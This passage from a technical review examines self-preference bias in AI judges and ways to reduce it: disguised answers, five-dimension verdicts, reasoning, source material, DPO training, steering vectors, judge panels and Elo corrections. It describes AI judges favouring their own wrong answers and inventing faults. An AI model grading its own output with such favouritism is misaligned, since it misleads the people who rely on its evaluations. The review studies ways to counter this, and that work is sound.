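The gains are real but small. Three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

In 2,500 blind comparisons, human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Judges reacted more strongly to edits in their own answers than to edits in other models' answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms work by making it harder for a judge to recognise its own text. But recognition fell by only 1 to 3 points in the table, and for Mistral-Small, correct picks rose more than five times as much as recognition fell. The synonyms may instead work by making the text less familiar to the judge.

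A disguise can also make the judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Suppose a judge's answer is correct in 66 of 100 pairs, and the disguise makes the judge abandon 3% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones. It then gains about 1.0 correct verdict and loses about 1.3. Something like this may have happened to DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy across all pairs fell by 2.8%. It deserved to win 66% of its comparisons but gave itself 73%. Accuracy across all pairs rose for six of the nine judges, three of them by less than 1%.

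Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, by 5.35%, but it probably had no self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same kind of test, this model picked its own losing answers 7.6 percentage points less often than other models' losing answers. Qwen2.5-7B also picked its own less often, by 6.5 points. Of the three judges they tested, only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own losing answers, by 6.5 points.

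### Removing more of the style

Mahbub and Feng tested whether removing all differences in style would help more than substituting two synonyms, which helps a little. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This increased both harmful self-preference and self-recognition.

Their explanation is that without differences in style, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. Disguising the answers can't remove this kind of preference, since the judge's task is to decide which answer is right. The judge may also have made the correct answer less convincing when paraphrasing it, because it disagreed with that answer.

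Style still mattered in a further test that paired each option with the other model's justification. The three larger judges chose the correct option more often when it came with a justification they had written. The two smaller judges became less accurate.

Restyling also helped with code. A separate model rewrote programs written by two Llama judges in a different style without changing what they did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own wrong programs with correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its share of correct verdicts from 22.7% to 54.5%. But it recognised its own program about as rarely as before (13.6% and 14.3%), so reduced recognition cannot explain the improvement.

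Disguising an answer requires an extra model call, and the judge no longer grades the generator's exact text. This is risky where wording matters, as in a contract or a prescription. The experimenter also has to know which answer the judge wrote, because Mahbub and Feng did not test edits to both answers at once. An experimenter who knows this can usually choose a different judge instead, which Mahbub and Feng also recommend.

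### Five choices instead of one

A judge that gives one overall verdict may base it on a single impression, such as a familiar layout. Yang and colleagues therefore had the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. They tested this on the four models with the highest self-preference in their main experiment, again using pairs of equally good answers.

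Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across the four models, mostly because LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. That is a fall of 0.02 to 0.035, compared with a typical standard error of 0.022 for a single measurement. Yang and colleagues report the reductions as statistically significant.

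The paper describes the baseline in two incompatible ways. According to the text, the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 10. But in the prompt that the text refers to, the judge sees both answers and replies with a single letter. The baseline values also match those in the main experiment, which used that prompt, so the baseline was almost certainly a plain pairwise comparison.

The published version of the new prompt also differs from the described method. It tells the judge to consider the five dimensions but allows only a single letter as output. The judge cannot write down its five choices, so a program cannot count a majority. The experiment may only have shown what happens when a prompt mentions five dimensions and tells the judge that this approach reduces bias.

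Yang and colleagues say that the judges remained about as good at telling good answers from bad ones, but give no figures for this. Before the change, the four models were right on 78% to 87% of clear-cut pairs. Even unchanged accuracy on such pairs would not show how well the judges compare answers of similar quality.

The measure counts only answers that the judge picks in both orders, so a judge's score can also fall because its verdicts become less consistent. If the new prompt had halved LongCat's rates for both its own answers and the comparison answers, the difference between them would have halved without any change in which answers LongCat favours.

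Writing out five choices adds only a few tokens, but deciding by simple majority can be risky because an answer with a serious factual error can win by four votes to one if it is relevant, detailed, logical and clear.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested whether judges pick their own wrong answers less often when they reason first. Five models gave their verdicts either immediately or after a short step-by-step explanation. To test long reasoning, the researchers used five related models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table shows how often, on average, the five judges picked their own answer when it was wrong and the other was right.

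| Reasoning | Maths (MATH500) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (MBPP+) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 65.9% | 52.2% | 0 |
| Short | 29.3% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 157 to 281 |
| Long | 21.7% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 479 to 1,348 |

Short reasoning produced most of the improvement on maths and knowledge questions, with a fraction of the computation that long reasoning required. Judges improved least on knowledge questions, probably because reasoning cannot supply a fact they never learned.

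The figures for long reasoning are less certain because the reasoning judges were different models grading their own answers, so they had different mistakes to recognise. On code, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B picked its own wrong program over a correct one from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B only 3.8% of the time. That rate requires at least 26 such comparisons, whereas the ordinary version probably had just nine, judging from its figures. The reasoning model may have written more wrong programs, some of them easy to spot.

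Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of short reasoning with their baseline and found mixed effects. The table compares the two studies for some of the judges. Each cell gives the value without reasoning, then with short reasoning. The last column gives the excess over other models' losing answers.

| Judge and task | Own wrong answer picked (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Own wrong answer picked (Roytburg and colleagues) | Excess in points (Roytburg and colleagues) |
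|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% → 19.3% | 49.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 59.5% → 27.0% | 35.7% → 45.9% | −2.8 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 71.0% → 56.2% | 49.1% → 46.6% | 12.4 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, knowledge | 68.4% → 63.3% | 60.0% → 69.6% | 12.9 → 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 73.4% → 68.5% | 65.4% → 68.2% | 23.3 → 9.7 |

The findings disagree partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer on 60 of 100 questions and another model's wrong answer on 50. With reasoning, these numbers drop to 30 and 15. The judge now picks its own wrong answer half as often, which is what Chen, Wei and colleagues measure. But the gap between the two numbers has grown from 10 points to 15, because reasoning helped even more with the other model's answers.

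This cannot be the whole explanation, because even before any correction the studies report different rates at which judges pick their own wrong answers. A likely reason is how they treat verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues count these as ties, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 0%. Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities over both orders, so the same judge would score 50%. If Qwen2.5-7B, after reasoning, picked its own wrong answer in both orders 19% of the time and tied 54% of the time, it would score 19% by the first method and 46% by the second, close to the published figures.

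The increases for Qwen on maths are also less certain than they look. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is based on 28 lost questions without reasoning and 122 cases with it, so the change from −2.8 to 18.4 points may partly reflect a different set of cases. On knowledge questions, the excess fell for all five judges, and the increase that Roytburg and colleagues describe appears only in the uncorrected rates. Across all tasks, the excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task.

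Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by making judges more accurate, whoever wrote the answers. This would also explain why it did not help in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where an explanation before the verdict sometimes slightly increased self-preference. The two answers in each pair were equally good, so there were few errors for reasoning to correct. Roytburg and colleagues did not test long reasoning, so it is unclear whether long reasoning reduces self-preference itself.

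### Giving the judge the source

A judge can't detect some errors from the answer alone. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in any of three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it detected that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

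A study by the company Hosho compared the same judges with and without the source material. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Access to the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's main judge, having the document reduced false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%.

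The source also seemed to help the judge find more errors, but this result is less certain. For 166 answers, the researchers varied whether the judge received the question, the source and a statement of what counts as a fault. Averaged over every order of adding these inputs, the source raised recall by 0.322, which means the judge found about 32 more of every 100 errors. This analysis was not the planned one. In the planned analysis, which also compared the judge with a different type of checker, the source added only 0.105, and the researchers' prediction failed.

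Recall also depends on the method used to match the judge's complaints to the known errors. In a larger sample, giving the judge the source raised recall from 65% to 91% under a lenient method but lowered it slightly, from 95% to 92%, under a strict one. The strict method gives credit whenever the judge quotes the faulty words, even if it complains about something else. A judge without the source quotes so much text that it gets credit for almost every error. Neither method is ideal, so the reduction in false alarms is the better reason to provide the source.

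With the source, balanced accuracy rose only slightly on some tasks, from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When judges checked translations from English, recall was 7 to 11 points lower with the original text than without it.

### When a reference answer gets in the way

For news summaries, adding a reference answer, which many test sets include, removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the source. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash judged individual sentences, about half of which contained an error.

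| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 54.4% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 53.5% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 73.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 57.9% |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 19.5 points, and adding the reference removed 16.0 of those points, or 82%. As in the example of the school fire, the judge flagged correct sentences that the reference left out. Two further runs gave nearly the same result, but they used the same judge and articles.

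The opposite happened when each question had a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Providing both raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the source alone. A reference is useful when it establishes the correct answer, as long as the judge doesn't reject it.

### How much source material, and in what form

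A judge can find nearly as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. Given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

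A wrong source does much more damage. When the researchers replaced the right document with one from another question, false alarms rose from 7.5 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source. These figures come from a different sample and are not comparable with the 3.36 above. If an automatic search supplies the source, someone should check that it finds the right documents.

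Two changes to the instructions also reduced false alarms. In the experiment with three inputs, telling the judge what counts as a fault removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every fault reduced them from 3.36 to 2.88, while recall fell by only half a point. More detailed instructions can also increase false alarms. In a test on whether answers followed instructions, a list of 25 types of requirement raised recall by 7.7 points but also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

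These false alarms matter most when another model acts on them. In a further experiment, a model revised its answers based on complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise its answers without giving it any complaints, the share rose to 87%.

### Having the judge answer first

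When there is no source or reference, the judge can answer the question itself and compare the responses with its own answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in 2023, on answers to ten maths questions. GPT-4 made 14 errors in 20 judgments with the default prompt, six when it reasoned step by step, and three when the prompt included an answer it had worked out separately. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also reports gains from using the judge's own answer as a reference, and finds that judging ability then correlates more closely with answering ability.

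This closer link is a disadvantage on questions the judge gets wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that on such questions, GPT-4o graded even worse with its own wrong answer as the reference than with no reference. In Gozel's coding experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 shared the misconception behind the faulty program, so writing its own program first gave it a faulty standard for judging others.

The method is worthwhile only if the judge can answer enough of the questions correctly. Suppose it raises the accuracy of verdicts by 10 points on questions that the judge can answer and lowers it by 15 points on the others. If the judge can answer 80% of the questions, overall accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points. If it can answer only half, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The gains and losses are equal when the judge can answer 60% of the questions.

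Seeing the question may be enough to cause this problem. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge without a source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and answer, but 20% when given only the answer. The question may have led the judge to form its own answer, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

Having the judge answer the question before it compares answers is especially risky when it also wrote one of them. Its new answer will often repeat the old one's mistake, so the old answer will look correct when the judge uses the new one as a reference.

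### A plain prompt and an improved version

A plain prompt for comparing two answers might look like this, with the words in braces standing for the actual texts:

```
Which of these two answers to the question is better?
Reply with A or B only.

Question: {question}
Answer A, by {model}: {answer}
Answer B, by {model}: {answer}
```

The following version applies the findings above to a question for which source material is available:

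```
Compare two answers to the question below. Use the numbered source
sentences as evidence, not what you remember about the subject.

A fault is a statement that contradicts the source, a factual claim the source does not support, or a missing point the question asks for. Differences in wording, style or length are not faults.

1. List the faults in each answer. For each fault, quote the words
   concerned or name the missing point, and give the number of the
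   source sentence you checked. If there are no faults, write "none".
2. Choose A or B for each of these: relevance, accuracy, depth,
   logic, clarity.
3. If only one answer has a fault that could seriously mislead the
   reader, choose the other answer. Otherwise choose the answer that
   won more of the five comparisons. Write A or B on the last line.

Question: {question}
Source: {numbered sentences}
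Answer A: {answer}
Answer B: {answer}
```

| Change | Error it targets | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model names | Bias from labels | The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (Chae and colleagues) | None |
| Source material | False beliefs, invented faults | False alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15% (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*) | Longer prompt |
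| Definition of a fault | Invented faults | 3.59 fewer false alarms per error-free answer (same study) | Someone has to write it for each task |
| Citation for each fault | Invented faults | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer (same study) | Half a point of recall |
| Faults before the verdict | Wrong verdicts in general | Judges picked their own wrong answers less often after short reasoning (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | Roughly 160 to 280 tokens |
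| Five separate choices | Self-preference | Average reduction of 31.5%, mostly from one model (Yang and colleagues) | A few tokens |

The evidence for the definition and the citations comes from judges that checked one answer at a time, so their effect may differ when a judge compares two answers. The rule that a serious fault overrides the five choices is an untested precaution against the four-to-one problem. The instruction not to rely on memory is also untested, and a judge may ignore it.

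The prompt still has to run with the two answers in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. For questions with a single correct answer, a human-checked reference answer can replace or accompany the source. For summaries and other tasks with many good answers, leaving the reference out is better.

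## Fine-tuning, steering and panels of judges

Anyone with a judge's weights can train the judge further (fine-tuning) or alter its internal activations while it runs (steering). Users without the weights can combine several judges or correct their scores afterwards. Few experiments have measured self-preference before and after training, and even fewer appear to have measured invented faults this way.

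### Four ways to train a judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge on evaluation prompts paired with graders' verdicts, raising the probability of each token in those verdicts. The judge learns the graders' mistakes as well as their standards, so if the graders favor long answers, the judge will also rate them higher.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the verdicts of a stronger judge, which are much cheaper than human verdicts. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, paid about $4,000 for GPT-4's scores and explanations on 100,000 pairs of answers. They used this data to train Vicuna models, early open chatbots with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Without this training, the 13-billion-parameter model failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions. The largest trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of the test questions.

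The 89% figure measures how well the student copies its teacher, so it means little to compare it, as Zhu and colleagues do, with the rate at which two people agree on MT-Bench, which is at most 82%. In a more useful test, with human labels, the student agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 66.5%. A student can therefore agree with people more often than its teacher does, but it can also inherit the teacher's factual errors and preference for text from related models.

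Preference optimisation trains on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the Bradley–Terry model. It needs no separate reward model and no new text from the model during training. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

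- x is the prompt, which for a judge contains the question and the two answers.
- y_w is the better output (the "winner") and y_l the worse one (the "loser"). For a judge, these are the right and the wrong verdict.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it.
- β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. A higher value keeps it closer.
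- σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a judge wrote answer B, which is worse than answer A. Before training, it gives the verdict "A" a probability of 0.2 and "B" 0.8. The judge and its copy are still identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Later in training, the judge gives "A" 0.6 and "B" 0.4. The ratios are now 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.1 × (log 3 − log 0.5)) = 0.61.

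In this example, the odds of "A" against "B" have risen sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. With β = 1, a twentyfold rise would bring σ to 0.95 and leave little to gain from further training. With β = 0.1, reaching the same σ would require a rise of about ten-trillion-fold, so the loss continues to change the model for much longer. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly compared with its frozen copy. Without this weighting, the model's output can degenerate.

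Reinforcement learning lets the judge work out its own reasoning. The judge reads two answers, writes an explanation and gives a verdict, and a program compares the verdict with a known label. Training then makes the judge more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct verdicts. *J1* (2025) uses this method even for questions without a single correct answer, since the program only has to check the verdict. On such questions, its judges beat the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

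*J1* also trained judges that score one answer at a time, using only pairwise labels, which reduced position bias. However, when the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge that rejects the worse answer because of an invented fault gets the same reward as one that finds the real fault.

| Method | Data it needs | Bias it could reduce | Bias it could import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with correct verdicts, often from people | Biases that the graders do not share | The graders' tastes and mistakes |
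| Distillation | A stronger judge's verdicts | Errors due to weak judging ability | The teacher's false beliefs and preference for related models |
| DPO | A right and a wrong verdict for each prompt | Self-preference, if the pairs include the judge's own losing answers | Any bias in the labels |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a known correct verdict | Errors that better reasoning would prevent | Invented reasons that happen to lead to the right verdict |

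### Training data that targets a bias

To reduce position bias, Zhu and colleagues added copies of training examples with the two answers swapped and the scores swapped to match. When they did this for the 7-billion-parameter judge with 3,500 training examples, the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed (75.9% to 76.5%). Training on 10,000 examples without swapped copies made the judge almost as consistent (78.3%) and improved agreement more, to 78.9%. Swapping is therefore mainly useful when new examples are expensive.

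A judge also has to learn what to do with a reference answer. Zhu and colleagues trained the same judge with references, without them, or with a random mixture, a method they call reference drop. Agreement with GPT-4 was:

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Mixture | 76.9% | 80.4% |

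The judge trained without references did worst when it was given one. It also became more biased, favouring the first answer on 29.4% of pairs, compared with 11.5% for the judge trained with references. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references avoided this problem and did not reduce agreement.

None of these examples trains a judge to follow a reference that contradicts its own answer, and prompting doesn't reliably fix this. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o random false references for science questions, its accuracy dropped by 48.7 percentage points. Stronger instructions to follow the reference only reduced the drop to 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it helped slightly when the false reference was plausible.

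Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on such conflicts but have not tested it. The training data could resemble their test questions. In the goalkeeper example, a judge that relies on its memory gets only two of the four combinations right, as does one that accepts every candidate. Only a judge that compares the candidate with the reference gets all four right. But this training could also make a judge follow references that are wrong by mistake, so it suits tasks where people have checked the references.

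In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to 12 other biases, which include preferences for length, confident wording and citations but not self-preference. In each training pair, they add the feature that judges favor to the worse answer. For example, the better answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one cites an invented handbook to claim the opposite. They report that training on these pairs reduces the biases and largely preserves the judges' general ability. However, if citations appeared only in worse answers, a judge might learn to distrust them, so the training data should also include good answers with citations.

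Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and fine-tune a second model to detect its biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested such a detector, RBD-8B, whose criticism the judge reads before it decides again. In most combinations of judge and bias, the judge did better when it criticised its own first verdict than when it read RBD-8B's criticism. Self-criticism raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B from 0.764 to 0.916 in the test for verbosity bias. But the judge was told which bias to look for, which makes the task easier than in ordinary use.

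### Pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse

The most direct way to train against self-preference is to show the judge pairs in which it wrongly chose its own answer. These pairs are not enough by themselves, because the right verdict would always be "the other answer", and the judge could learn that rule without getting better at comparing answers.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore had good reason to include other pairs in *Breaking the Mirror*. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose between the summaries. Three uninvolved models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) supplied the ground-truth labels by majority vote. Llama's choices fell into three groups: biased choices, where it wrongly chose its own summary; correct choices of its own summary; and correct choices of GPT-3.5's.

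Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all three groups with DPO, using the uninvolved models' choice as the better verdict. Afterwards, Llama changed 49% of its biased votes, 11% of its correct votes for its own summaries and 8% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5's. This is one of the few published measurements of self-preference before and after training a judge. The researchers do not describe a separate test set, so Llama may have seen the test pairs in training, which could make the results too favourable.

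The other before-and-after figures come from the experiment in which Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same conversations without training them to judge. The researchers suspect that some self-preference remained because differences from the models' original training persisted.

### Steering

Steering changes a judge's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token after each layer of the model. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a tendency such as self-preference corresponds to a particular direction in the activations, adding a vector that points the opposite way should weaken it.

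Barzdukas and colleagues built such vectors in two ways. The simpler one, contrastive activation addition (CAA), compares average activations:

v = average activations for unbiased votes − average activations for biased votes

Suppose each layer had only two numbers, and their averages were (2, 1) for unbiased votes and (1, 3) for biased ones. Subtracting the biased average from the unbiased one gives the vector (1, −2). With a multiplier of 0.1, the researchers would add (0.1, −0.2) to the activations at the chosen layer whenever the judge runs. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer. The researchers took the averages over the last ten tokens.

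The second method finds the vector by optimisation. It starts from biased votes and adjusts the vector, with the model's weights frozen, to reduce

loss = −log P(desired verdict) − log(1 − P(biased verdict))

Both probabilities come from the model with the vector added. This method needs far fewer examples than CAA. The researchers tested vectors from both methods. They built the vectors either with the authorship of the summaries hidden or with labels showing which summary was the judge's own. The table below compares these vectors with DPO. Its last column applies the published rates to a hypothetical set of 100 votes. Of these, 30 are biased, 40 are correct votes for the judge's own summary and 30 are correct votes for the other one, so 70 are correct before any change.

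| Method | Biased votes changed | Correct votes for own summary changed | Correct votes for other summary changed | Correct votes out of 100 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |
| CAA, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| CAA, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 56 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |

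Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased votes, twice as many as DPO. But in the example only DPO makes the judge more accurate overall, because the vectors also overturn many correct votes. The best vector would give higher overall accuracy than DPO only if roughly 45% or more of all votes were biased.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or may not correspond to a simple direction at all. A simpler possible explanation for the CAA results is that the vector makes the judge choose the other model's summary regardless of which is better. That would change nearly all of the judge's votes for its own summary, right or wrong, and few of its other votes. The optimised vector's training data had a similar weakness, because it contained only biased votes and so the desired verdict was always the other model's summary.

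The researchers also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference, but it changed none of the biased votes. According to the published figures, it changed 100% of the correct votes for the judge's own summary and 88% of those for the other summary, which would mean the judge then contradicted the ground truth almost every time. These two figures are probably the shares of votes that stayed the same.

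### Were the votes biased at all?

The ground truth is a more serious problem. Human raters checked 283 of the uninvolved models' decisions. They agreed with 84.7% of those that confirmed Llama's vote for its own summary and 90.5% of those that confirmed its vote for the other summary, but only 43.8% of those that marked a vote as biased. If the raters always had to choose one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in the remaining 56.2% of those cases.

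A vector that changes 97 of 100 supposedly biased votes would then correct about 42 and make about 55 wrong. DPO used the same labels, so its figure of 49% is equally doubtful. Training or steering a judge with such labels could make it agree more with the three uninvolved models and less with people.

Even with perfect labels, many of the votes would be ordinary errors. Most of the same team later introduced the evaluator-quality baseline, which Roytburg and colleagues used to show that Llama-3.1-8B picked its own losing answers to everyday prompts 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more than it picked other models' losing answers. They warn that a remedy meant to lower the uncorrected rate may target noise instead of self-preference.

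A better training set would match each of the judge's own losing answers with another model's losing answer to the same question. The experimenter could then check whether training reduces the difference between the two rates or only makes the judge more accurate in general. Neither Barzdukas and colleagues nor Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this difference before and after training.

### Panels

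A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by vote or average. It needs no training and no access to the judges' weights. If one of three judges scores its own answer 0.9 points too high and the other two are neutral, the panel's average is only 0.3 points too high. In a majority vote, the biased judge decides the outcome only when the other two disagree.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tested a panel of three small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, they compared each judge with human graders, using Cohen's kappa:

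| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost about a seventh as much. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4's prompt, because an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and it was slightly lower on HotpotQA.

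The gap between the panel's scores and human scores also varied less from model to model. Verga and colleagues measured the difference between the accuracy that each judge assigned to a model and the accuracy that people assigned, using questions that require several steps. These differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge with the largest spread. On one of the two datasets, each model that also served as a judge received its most generous score from itself, so giving that judge only part of the vote should reduce this bias.

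### Why shared errors survive a vote

Suppose three judges each grade 100 answers and each gets 20 wrong. The number of wrong majority verdicts depends on how much their errors overlap:

| Overlap of errors | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same answer | 0 |
| The judges err independently | 10.4 |
| All three err on the same 10 answers, and independently on the rest | 13.1 |
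| All three err on the same 20 answers | 20 |

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two judges are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. In the third row, the ten shared errors might all concern taking ibuprofen with warfarin, which each judge wrongly treats as harmless. All three judges then vote for the wrong verdict on these ten answers. On the other 90 answers, each judge makes ten more errors, and the majority vote leaves about 3.1 wrong verdicts.

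Unanimous verdicts also become less trustworthy. With independent errors, 98% of them are correct. With the ten shared errors, only 86% are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to express the overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In the example with ten shared errors, φ is 0.44, so the three judges are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) = 1.6 votes.

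Kohli tested nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

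The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using more complex statistical methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. However, a separate test on comparing chatbot answers gave a similar 2.0 effective votes. A panel also has an advantage that this comparison leaves out, which is that it at least avoids relying on the worst judge alone when there is no labelled data to show which is best.

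### Choosing judges and voting rules

Adding more judges hardly helps. With an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of task and found that together they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes is more promising. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied by their measure, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate but largely duplicated the others, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gain in accuracy is small, and finding the right replacements requires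 human labels.

A stricter voting rule can prevent some harmful errors. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. Suppose each of three judges approves 20% of faulty queries and 80% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, the panel approves only 0.8% of faulty queries, but also only 51% of correct ones. If a shared misconception leads all three judges to approve the same 10% of faulty queries, the panel approves at least that 10%, however strict the voting rule.

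### Learning a correction from the panel

A panel has to run every judge on every comparison. *UDA* ("unsupervised debiasing alignment"; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel to train a correction that can then be applied to each judge's scores separately. The method needs no human labels.

UDA modifies the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

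K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, here 32. If two models have equal ratings, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to set K and the result for each comparison. The judge first answers the question itself, and the network receives measures of how similar the two competing answers are to each other and to the judge's own. If the winner closely resembles the judge's answer, the network might reduce K to 10 and count the win as 0.7. The winner then gains only 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

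Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts by ten models that judged one another's answers, and tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels:

| Method | Spread between judges (standard deviation in Elo points) | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one judge | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA, one judge | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
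| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

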